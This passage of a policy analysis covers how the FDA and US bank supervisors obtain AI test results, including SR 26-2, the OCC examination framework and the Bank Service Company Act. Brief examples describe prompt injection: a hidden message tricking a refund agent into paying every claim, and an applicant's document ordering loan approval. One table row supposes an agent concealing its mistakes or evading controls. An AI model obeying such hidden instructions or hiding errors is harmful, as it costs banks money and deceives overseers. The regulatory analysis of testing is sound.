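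The argument for this trade is that no practical test before sale can cover everything users will ask, and that the device may change after release. A developer might update the underlying model, and a device built on it could give different advice the next day, although the device maker changed nothing. If the maker has benchmark results from before the update, it can rerun the same tests and look for a decline. The FDA is also asking how makers should detect such updates and which changes need its authorization. A predetermined change control plan may not help much if the device maker cannot predict what the model developer will change.

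But monitoring may be slow to find rare errors. If clinicians reviewed 200 conversations a month from the chatbot in the earlier example, they would find one dangerous answer about every five months, on average. The FDA also has less leverage once a product is on sale.

Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, while the premarket testing suggestions seem to fit existing processes. She notes that the FDA's device center has previously suggested accepting less premarket certainty in exchange for data collected later, but in her firm's experience has been reluctant to do so.

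### Foundation model master files

A company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model may know little about how the model's developer trained and tested it, and the FDA has the same problem when it reviews the chatbot. The agency has suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" as a remedy.

The FDA already accepts master files from suppliers that want to keep information from their customers. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compared the idea with drug regulation. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients or process to a drugmaker, but the FDA needs those details to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

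For an AI model, the process would work like this:

1. The model's developer sends confidential information about the model directly to the FDA.
2. The developer authorizes a device maker to refer to the file.
3. The device maker cites the file in its own application, without necessarily seeing the contents.
4. FDA reviewers use the file when they assess that device.

The file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known limitations and failures, its results on health care benchmarks, and its performance for different groups of patients. It could also cover safeguards, whether audit logs are available, and commitments about updates. One file could serve many device makers, so they would not each have to seek the same information.

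This would be a new way for a sectoral regulator to see a frontier developer's test results, but it has large gaps. A developer could decline to file, or file only favorable results. It would not have to run new tests. Filing would not amount to FDA approval of the model, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The FDA could put some indirect pressure on model developers. If reviewers told a device maker that they could not assess its chatbot without more information about the model, the maker would have to get the developer's cooperation or switch to another model. This might work well if the developer wants to sell to many medical companies, but a start-up that accounts for a tiny share of the developer's revenue would have much less influence.

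The FDA probably could not make these files compulsory for developers under its current rules. The legal definition of a device includes components, so the agency could argue that a model built into a device is a component. But the FDA's quality rules generally do not apply to companies that make only components, and the maker of the finished device is responsible for checking its suppliers. The component argument also would not cover a model that no one has built into a device.

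### Comments and next steps

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper by the October 19 deadline or soon after, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The Chamber said its own comments drew on feedback from foundation model providers as well as device makers.

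In the dispute over who should be responsible for safety, provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for how these devices perform, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A small clinic cannot run thousands of test conversations after every model update, but it can notice local problems, such as a chatbot that misunderstands its patients' dialect. Monitoring therefore probably needs some help from providers, even if the legal duty falls on companies.

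The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before applying the risk grid. It argues that neither the use of generative AI, nor the clinical setting, nor the presence of safeguards should decide that question by itself. That position would also weaken the Petrie-Flom argument, which treats missing safeguards as evidence of a medical purpose.

In an earlier consultation, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said the FDA already had what it needed to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, 2025).

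The FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance by early December 2026, and Covington warned that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. But it authorized the first device with a predetermined change control plan in 2020, before it had issued that guidance and before Congress had written such plans into law. Its first policies on generative AI may likewise appear in decisions about individual devices.

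## Bank supervisors and the testing of banks' models

A US bank usually doesn't need a regulator's approval before using a model to decide who gets a loan. Banks have more freedom in this respect than medical device makers or California robotaxi companies. But federal examiners have standing access to the model's test results and to the people who produced them.

The banking agencies have also published non-binding guidance on how banks should test their models, and they rewrote it in April 2026. Their power to examine banks comes from statutes, which the agencies cannot change.

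### The power to examine

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The OCC supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises most other state-chartered banks.

Section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets OCC examiners thoroughly examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Sections 325 and 1820(b) give the Federal Reserve and the FDIC similar powers over the banks they supervise. Under Section 1820(d), an insured bank must normally have a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. None of these provisions mentions models or AI, but a lending model is part of a bank's affairs.

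If a bank refuses to hand over its files, the agency can issue a subpoena under Sections 1820(c) and 1818(n). Banks seldom refuse, because examiners give each bank a confidential rating, and a poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and block a merger.

The examination statutes give agencies access to records and staff but no express power to order a new test. An agency can require one indirectly under section 1818(b), which lets it order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice and correct the resulting problems. If a bank were making large numbers of loans with an untested model, for example, the agency could require a test as part of the correction.

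### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2011, and for 15 years it was the main official account of how banks should test models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition covered credit scores, fraud detectors and forecasts of losses in a recession, and could also cover a fairly simple spreadsheet.

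The agencies expected banks to validate their models, which meant checking that each one worked as intended and suited its business use. Validation had three main elements:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis: how the model's predictions compare with what actually happened.

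The people testing a bank's model were supposed to be independent of those who built or used it, with no stake in whether it passed. They also needed enough expertise to find its weaknesses and enough authority in the bank to get them fixed. The agencies called this kind of review "effective challenge".

SR 11-7 was never legally binding, but banks had good reason to treat it as binding. Examiners had few other written standards for judging a bank's models. An examiner who found a bank's validation weak could record a "matter requiring attention", a formal request that the bank fix a problem, and could consider the weakness when rating the bank.

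Some people read requirements into the guidance that the agencies had not written. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models every year, and that examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often it validated them. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* described this as a correction of earlier misinterpretations.

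The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The article treats this as a sign that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory weight despite being labeled guidance. The GAO's conclusion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Act requires agencies to send Congress many nonbinding documents.

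### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve numbered the new guidance SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The two versions differ on several points:

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
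| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | No general exclusion | Excluded, if no such theory underpins them |
| Which banks | No general size threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned, but the broad definition could cover it | Out of scope |
| A bank that does not follow it | No statement on supervisory criticism | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

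In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC said the guidance may also be relevant to a bank with less than $30 billion in assets if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. The main audience is still small, since only 57 banks in the federal system had more than $10 billion in assets, according to the OCC (2025), and fewer still can have had more than $30 billion.

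The promise of no criticism was already in the OCC's 2021 rule on guidance, but repeating it in the document that banks' model-testing staff use probably gave it more effect.

The agencies kept the main principles of validation, including testing, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) presented the change as a move toward practices that vary with a bank's size and how it uses models.

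The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet in its examination handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, both of which its examiners had used.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It does not cover a chatbot that reads loan applications and writes summaries for the loan officer, although a bank might use both on the same application.

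### Validating a credit-default model

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates the probability that a borrower will default on a personal loan within 12 months. The bank sorts borrowers into five risk bands, A to E. A year later, a validator who had no part in building the model compares its predictions with the outcomes of 10,000 loans:

| Band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Observed default rate |
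|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 18 | 0.5% |
| B | 3,000 | 1.5% | 45 | 49 | 1.6% |
| C | 1,800 | 4.0% | 72 | 88 | 4.9% |
| D | 900 | 10.0% | 90 | 126 | 14.0% |
| E | 300 | 25.0% | 75 | 79 | 26.3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.0% | 302 | 360 | 3.6% |

The model ranks borrowers well, because the default rate rises from each band to the next. But it predicted 302 defaults and there were 360, which is 19% more. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about 16, so a gap of 58 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Defaults are not fully independent, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so the validator should check whether the economy got worse that year before concluding that the model is at fault.

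A general downturn would probably have raised defaults in every band, but most of the gap is in band D. The bank earns $700 on a typical loan before credit losses and loses $6,000 when a borrower defaults. At the predicted default rate of 10%, credit losses average $600 per loan, which leaves a profit of $100. At the observed rate of 14%, they average $840, and the bank loses an average of $140 per loan in the band.

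The validator then looks at where the band D loans came from. An online broker that started sending customers to the bank last year supplied 200 of them, and 54 of those borrowers defaulted. Of the other 700 borrowers, 72 defaulted, and the model had predicted 70. The model therefore works for the kind of customer it was built on but not for the broker's customers. Raising every band D prediction to 14% would correct the total but would overcharge most of the band and still undercharge the broker's customers. The bank would do better to stop taking the broker's loans, or to collect enough data on them to rebuild the model.

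This test covers only people the bank lent to, so it cannot show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The results also come a year late. Before launch, the bank can test the model only on older loans that it kept out of the development data, and those would not include any from the new broker.

An examiner reviewing the model could ask to see:

- the original description of the model's purpose, data and assumptions
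- the validation report, with evidence that the validator was independent of the developers
- the table above, and the equivalent for earlier years
- records of when managers learned about band D and what they did
- a log of cases in which loan officers overrode the model
- a list of changes to the model since its last validation.

The examiner could also interview the validator. That can be useful if the written report is reassuring because a manager removed the validator's doubts.

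### Models a bank buys

Many banks buy their credit models from specialist companies, which may keep the formula secret. The bank is still responsible for lending safely and legally. Under SR 11-7, the agencies expected the bank to get evidence from the seller about the model's design, intended use and test results, and then to check how the model performed on the bank's own customers. The 2026 guidance also covers validating purchased products.

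A bank can do a good deal of testing without seeing the formula. In the example above, it could have sent the seller 10,000 old applications, received a prediction for each and drawn up the same table. It would need to check that the seller had not used those loans to build the model, as may have happened if the seller pools data from many banks. The bank could also ask for subgroup results, notice of any changes and a right to the seller's latest validation report. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the seller still wants the sale.

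A general-purpose model from a frontier developer is harder to check. A bank that uses one to summarize loan files could measure how well it does that task by testing it on 500 files with agreed correct summaries, and could repeat the test each time the developer updates the model. But the bank, like a device maker, would still depend on the developer for information about the training data or about failures elsewhere, and a community bank will normally have to accept the developer's standard terms.

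The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House's science office that supervisors' expectations for AI governance were unclear, including for AI that banks buy from others. It said this could create barriers.

New guidance on third-party risk may help. The OCC proposed it in September 2026 and extended the comment period on November 13, according to its *2026 bulletins* (2026). The agencies also get some information about suppliers without relying on banks, since the OCC examines certain services that other companies provide to banks.

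### Questions about generative AI in routine examinations

The agencies excluded generative AI from the 2026 guidance, which left examiners with no written federal standards for testing it, but examiners still started asking about it. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters article published in The Daily Record in June 2026, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map out their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. One source said that AI now came up in every bank examination.

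According to three unnamed sources, examiners wanted to know:

- what data an AI tool could reach, and whether it could infer information it was not authorized to have
- whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut the tool down, and who had authority to use it
- how the bank made sure that its suppliers, and their subcontractors, met its own standards.

One of the sources said examiners also asked how the bank would leave a supplier after a security breach.

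Most of these questions are about controls rather than test results. A bank could describe an excellent kill switch without knowing how often its chatbot gives customers wrong information about fees. According to the article, the agencies were trying to learn how banks used the technology and had not yet started telling them what to do. Broad questions make sense for that purpose.

State regulators went further in putting their questions in writing. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks are small, however, and the banks that the OCC supervises hold 66% of all US bank assets.

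If a bank says it uses no AI, state examiners could still ask for its software and supplier inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). This is a sensible check because the bank may be sincerely mistaken. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be pasting customer letters into a chatbot that the bank never approved.

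Banks can also use a voluntary AI risk framework for financial firms, which a partnership of bank executives, regulators and others adapted from one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). It includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix that matches risks with controls.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which contains a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI). Some federal documents have used this term for artificial intelligence since an executive order that autumn, and it does not imply superhuman ability. The OCC called the framework the first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' use of AI, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). The framework applies mainly to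 the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

The OCC tells examiners to focus more on what could go wrong and how much the bank has delegated than on how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance would probably not cover that simple agent, since it excludes both agentic AI and software that only follows fixed rules.

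The framework has sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring, and third-party and vendor risk. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle disputed card payments and issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. The agent handles 5,000 disputes a month and decides 99% of them correctly. An examiner could use the framework to consider several points:

- Risk: The agent makes about 50 mistakes a month. If every one were a wrongful refund of the full $200, the bank would lose $10,000, which it could easily afford.
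- Human control: A person could approve each refund in advance, which the OCC calls "human in the loop", or monitor the agent and step in when necessary, which it calls "human on the loop". At this volume the bank would probably choose the second.
- Monitoring: The OCC wants attention to rare, serious events as well as average performance. If criminals found a message that tricked the agent into paying every claim, 5,000 false claims would cost the bank $1 million. The 99% accuracy figure would give no warning of this.
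- Testing: The bank should therefore try to trick the agent itself, or hire someone else to.

The OCC does not set a required number of test cases or a pass mark. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the appropriate range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. The refund agent would need more testing than a tool that drafts internal emails.

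The OCC groups the vendor component with testing, documentation and internal audit under the heading "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls keep working. It also recognizes that a bank may need to adapt its validation if it uses another company's model or one that changes continuously. For example, a yearly validation would be of little use for a model that the developer updates every month.

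The OCC wrote the framework almost entirely in terms of what a bank "may" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency also said that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that it does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. But Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that knows an examiner has a list of sixteen topics will probably prepare an answer on each, much as banks did with SR 11-7.

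### The promised request for information

The agencies left generative AI out of the April guidance but said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request creates no duties, but it lets banks, suppliers and the public submit evidence before the agencies decide whether to write new guidance.

The agencies do not seem to have issued the request. The OCC's list of bulletins did not include it by November 13, seven months after the announcement, although the list had other interagency documents. The OCC's framework for examiners therefore came out before the agencies had held the public consultation they promised.

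### Whether examiners have lost leverage

Supporters of the April changes argue that the old guidance was a poor fit for newer models and delayed useful ones. Validators could test a default model by comparing 302 predicted defaults with 360 real ones, but a chatbot that drafts letters produces no single number to compare with an outcome. According to the *American Banker* article, applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models created uncertainty and slowed thoughtful deployment. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. It would be wasteful to put a tool that sorts internal emails through the same process as a model that decides on mortgages.

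The same article supports removing the old framework but warns that, without a replacement, examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI, and the bank will have to devise an answer with no agreed standard. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) makes the related point that banks must manage the risks of these systems whether or not regulators have published guidance.

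Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

Harker is right about access, because an examiner can still demand the default table under the same statute as in 2011. The harder case is a bank that has no such table. Under SR 11-7, the examiner could point to an official description of good practice that the bank had not met. The agencies have now said they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance, so the examiner needs to show that the bank has broken a law or is operating unsafely.

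That may be difficult. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit matters requiring attention mainly to violations of law and to practices that could materially harm a bank's financial condition, and the OCC issued a final rule on the subject in August 2026. In the example above, the 58 extra defaults cost the bank $348,000. That loss is too small to materially harm a bank with $50 billion in assets, so under the proposed standard an examiner might be unable to insist on a correction, even though the model was plainly wrong about the broker's customers. The examiner would have a stronger case if the model's errors also violated laws against lending discrimination.

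Examiners have therefore probably lost some leverage, mostly over real problems that have not yet cost banks much money, which are the kind testing is best at finding. The effect should be smaller at large banks, which built validation departments under the old guidance and have their own financial reasons to keep them. It may be greater for generative AI, because fewer banks had established ways of testing it before the guidance changed.

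### Secrecy

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because examination findings are secret by law. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from disclosure (5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(8)). Under the agencies' regulations, the findings generally belong to the agency, and a bank may not publish them without permission. An examiner who discloses them without authority can face criminal charges. The people who told Reuters about the AI questions declined to be named because the discussions were private.

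Supervisors keep their findings secret because depositors who learned that examiners doubted a bank's loss forecasts might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. Bankers may also speak more openly if they know their answers will stay private.

A bank can generally publish test results it produced for its own business, but it seldom has a reason to. Agencies must normally publish formal enforcement orders, but examiners settle most problems without one. As a result, there is no public count of how many banks have failed to validate a lending model or have changed an AI system because an examiner objected. The FDA's summaries of authorized devices leave out a great deal, but researchers can still use them to count the devices with no reported clinical study.

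Secrecy can also prevent banks from learning from one another. If examiners tell one bank that a supplier's model performs badly, that bank generally can't share the finding with another of the supplier's customers. The second bank may have to discover the fault for itself, possibly after making bad loans for a year. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) lists confidential supervisory information among the challenges in managing third-party risk.

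## Whether bank supervisors could examine an AI developer

A bank that rents a general-purpose model usually knows little about how the developer tested it, so an examiner who wants the test results may have to get them from the developer. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 might make that possible, because it lets the federal banking agencies examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks.

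### What the Act covers

Around 1960, small banks were setting up joint companies to clear checks more cheaply. The original Bank Service Company Act required banks to ensure by contract that regulators had access to these companies, and in 1978 Congress gave regulators more direct authority over outside suppliers. Richards, who managed technology supervision at the Federal Reserve in the late 1990s, recounts this history in *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*.

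The main provision today is 12 U.S.C. § 1867(c), part of the Bank Service Company Act. It applies when a federally examined bank, or its subsidiary or affiliate, "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise" a service that the Act authorizes. The performance of that service is then "subject to regulation and examination" by the bank's federal agency, as fully as if the bank did the work itself on its own premises.

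Section 1863 of the U.S. Code lists the basic services:

- sorting and posting checks and deposits
- calculating and posting interest and other credits and charges
- preparing and mailing checks, statements, notices and similar items
- "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions".

The next section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1864*, adds services other than deposit-taking that the Federal Reserve had allowed bank holding companies to provide before November 12, 1999. These include processing financial data.

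### Who performs the service, and for whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are not themselves "bank service companies". In CounselStack's copy of the Act, that term covers only companies that insured banks wholly own. An agency would therefore have to rely on Section 1867(c), and its authority would depend on how the bank gets the model:

- The bank contracts with the developer and sends its data to the developer's servers. The developer is performing a service for the bank, so this is the easiest case for an agency.
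- The bank buys loan-processing software from another company, which sends the data on to the developer's model. The agency can examine the software company's service. It could argue that the words "or otherwise" also cover the developer's part, since the bank's work is being done there, but the bank has no contract with the developer.
- The bank downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and runs the model on its own computers. The developer performs no continuing service, so the Act probably does not apply to it.

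The last arrangement matters because many open-weight models come from China. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks in October 2026 whether they used Chinese-developed AI. If a bank has downloaded such a model, the agency can examine what the bank does with it but has no obvious way to get the developer's test results under this Act.

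The agencies should already know about many of these contracts. A bank must notify its agency of a covered service within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. Shearman & Sterling's *Fintechs May Be Subject To The Bank Service Company Act* (2021) points out that the bank does not have to tell the supplier, so an AI developer could be unaware that an agency has been notified about its service.

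### Whether a general-purpose model is a covered service

The statute describes tasks, so whether bank supervisors could examine an AI developer depends on what the bank uses the developer's model for. Suppose a bank uses one model for four jobs.

The bank uses the model to copy applicants' incomes from pay slips into loan files. This is clerical work, and it would be covered if a human clerk at an outside company did it. The bank also uses the model to estimate how many borrowers will default, which is a statistical function.

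The third job is answering customers' questions through a chatbot in the bank's app. The American Bankers Association's *Bank Service Company Act* says the agencies have interpreted the duty to notify them as covering internet and mobile banking. They would probably treat the chatbot as covered too. The fourth job, making pictures for an advertising campaign, has little in common with anything on the list.

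A developer could object that it supplies a general tool and that the bank does the clerical work with it. That argument works well for a word processor installed on the bank's computers, but less well for a model on the developer's servers that receives the pay slip, reads it and returns the figures.

The developer could also argue that "similar functions" covers only routine work like the examples listed before it, not everything a general-purpose AI model can do. A court would decide the question without deferring to the agencies, because the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The agencies would be safest starting with a use that closely matches the list, such as bookkeeping.

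### How much of the developer's testing an examiner could see

The Act covers the performance of the service. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report* (February 2023) says the authority does not extend to "the service provider more generally". On that reading, a contract to process pay slips would not give a bank examiner access to all of a developer's files.

No court seems to have decided how far an examination of a model could go, but the likely answers differ by type of test:

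| Developer's test results | Connection with the bank's service | Could an examiner demand them? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at copying figures from pay slips | This is the service | Yes, if the service is covered |
| Recovery from outages and protection of bank data | A failure would disrupt the service or expose customers | Yes |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in documents | An applicant could hide an order to approve the loan | Probably |
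| Whether the model deceives users or evades controls | An agent handling accounts might conceal its mistakes | Arguable |
| Ability to break into computer systems | Attackers could use the model against any bank, customer or not | Doubtful |
| Ability to help someone make a biological weapon | None | Almost certainly not |

An agency could seek broader access by arguing that the developer should be treated like a bank that had trained the model itself. An examiner could inspect all of that bank's affairs, including every safety test.

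The developer could reply that the comparison determines how thoroughly an agency may examine the service, but does not let the agency examine the rest of the company as if it were a bank. That reply fits the statute better, because Congress made "such performance" subject to examination. Even so, the results in the first three rows would be useful. For example, a developer may have found that hidden instructions work on its model once in 200 attempts and not have told the bank.

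Examiners would review existing results. If the developer had never tested the model on pay slips, the Act contains no express power to require that test.

The agencies can issue regulations and orders under the Act. They used this power to issue a rule, with a compliance date of May 2022, requiring suppliers of covered services to notify affected banks of a computer-security incident that disrupts those services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. The rule would probably apply if a developer's model processed a bank's payments and a cyberattack took it offline for five hours.

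The agencies could try a similar rule on testing. It would require a developer that supplies covered services to give client banks specified test results and tell them about major model updates. This would be more useful than occasional examinations because every client bank would get the information before relying on the model. The agencies would have to show that the results concerned the covered service, and the developer could challenge the rule in court.

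### How supervisors examine technology suppliers

The agencies have examined suppliers for decades. They coordinate the work through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, and by 1982 they had a joint program for the largest national suppliers, such as payment processors and makers of the software banks use to keep accounts. According to Richards, that program covered between 12 and 20 companies. The agencies never published the list, and they restructured and renamed the program in 2018. They eventually examined more than 200 companies, including smaller suppliers.

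The agencies choose which services to examine based on how critical each one is, how many banks use it and how much risk it creates for them. A model used by 400 banks to screen payments would be a much stronger candidate than one used by three banks to draft memos.

When supervisors examine banks one by one, each bank may have to discover a supplier's faults for itself. Examining the supplier partly solves this problem, because its client banks can then see part of the report. But neither the supplier nor its clients may disclose the findings, so a bank still choosing a supplier cannot see them.

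Supervisors have seldom taken public action against suppliers. In 1999 they reached a written agreement with First Data over its preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. In 2013 they reached another with Jack Henry, a bank software company, over its disaster recovery plans.

Supervisors' power over a supplier that refused to cooperate is less clear. The Act expressly applies Section 1818, the banking agencies' enforcement statute, to bank service companies, but not to outside suppliers. Richards doubts that the agencies could use civil penalties or cease-and-desist orders against these suppliers, and recalls that some resisted examination but nobody formally tested the question.

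An agency could instead pressure the supplier through its client banks, much as the FDA could through device makers. This might work poorly with a frontier developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere, and it could hurt banks that had built the model into their systems.

#### Cloud companies

Cloud computing raised the same problem before generative AI did, because a few large technology companies supplied many banks with a general-purpose service. The ABA Banking Journal reported in 2023 that the agencies have authority under the Act to examine cloud providers and have gained expertise in evaluating security controls through examinations. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

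These examinations are a useful precedent for AI developers because they show that the agencies do not limit the Act to companies that specialize in banking. Cloud companies, like AI developers, sell the same service to retailers, hospitals and banks. But data storage and processing fit the Act's list more easily than many uses of a general-purpose model do, and examiners can assess whether a cloud service is secure without examining the behavior of a model running on it.

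### The case for a narrow reading

According to the consultancy FedFin, the agencies have successfully treated the Act as covering any supplier that has a contract with a bank, and can examine that supplier "as if it were a bank". This reading is broader than the statute's text, which refers to listed services and their performance.

In the 1990s, Fein, a lawyer with banking clients, objected to a broad reading in *N.Y. Fed Stirs Up a Bureaucratic Nightmare*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked the banks it supervised to list all their arrangements with outside service providers. Fein said that banks and regulators had largely ignored the reporting duty until then. She warned that the New York Fed's interpretation could subject accountants, lawyers and storage companies to bank examination, which Congress was unlikely to have intended, and she urged Congress to repeal the provision.

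Congress kept the agencies' authority to examine banks' suppliers, and the agencies continued to use it, so an argument based on long disuse would be hard to make today. Fein's point about limits is still persuasive, because if any contract with a bank were enough, examiners could inspect companies whose work is unrelated to banking, such as a plant-care firm.

Richards's objection is more practical. She thinks the agencies are poorly placed to assess sophisticated global technology companies. They have perhaps 600 technology examiners out of about 10,000 examiners, often with dated skills. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2017 that the program for large suppliers had no formal governance structure. A 2023 audit at the FDIC found that reports could take six months to reach client banks. A developer might update its model several times in that period, so a bank could receive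 a report on a version it no longer used.

Richards would keep the Act for narrow purposes such as incident notices and give the agencies clearer authority to step in when a supplier is failing. That is a strong argument against sending ordinary technology examiners to evaluate a frontier model, but a weaker one against requiring the developer to hand over the results of tests it has already run, since the agencies could hire specialists to review them.

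Cunningham (2024) takes a more favorable view in *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, published in the *Duke Law Journal*. Cunningham describes the Act as a protection against the risks of outside suppliers, which grow as more banks depend on fewer companies, but concludes that parts of it need revising, including its scope and enforcement powers. The agencies could make their oversight of suppliers more transparent without waiting for Congress.

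### What supervisors did about Mythos

No agency seems to have used the Act to examine Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's AI models, or publicly proposed to do so. But supplier examinations are confidential, so one could have taken place without the public knowing.

The best evidence of how supervisors approach a frontier developer is their response to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems first.

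On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the program, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five large banks. The two officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to a source quoted by RTÉ. Canada's bank regulator also warned banks' technology chiefs that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

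The Washington meeting produced no rules and no written record, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The article argues that a bank might later be sued for ignoring the warning when there is no official account of what the warning was. It proposes that regulators set out when they will call such meetings and give those who attend a confidential written summary, which would go to each bank's board-level risk committee. This would help banks act on a warning but would not give regulators any new right to the developer's test results.

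In May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give the banks time to strengthen their systems (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). Their examiners stayed in contact with the banks, and the OCC was also running its own trial of Mythos.

The Federal Reserve had more trouble getting access. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed went without the model for at least three months after the April meeting, while some of the banks it supervised were using it to find and repair weaknesses. The Fed declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it had asked for access. If it had, the delay would suggest that even the most powerful bank supervisor depended on the developer's consent.

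The Act might not have helped much. An agency could have argued that scanning a bank's software for weaknesses is data processing, and then examined how Anthropic performed that service. But the right to examine a service does not clearly include a right to use the model. Also, the main danger was that criminals would use a similar model against banks, and a bank faces that danger whether or not it has a contract with Anthropic.

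Supervisors could get information about Mythos indirectly, by using their ordinary powers to ask JPMorgan or Goldman Sachs what the model had found in the bank's own systems. Those results would show a lot about the model's abilities, but not what Anthropic had learned from its own tests.

Anand and colleagues reported that by October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defense and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. All of these efforts applied to banks, not developers.

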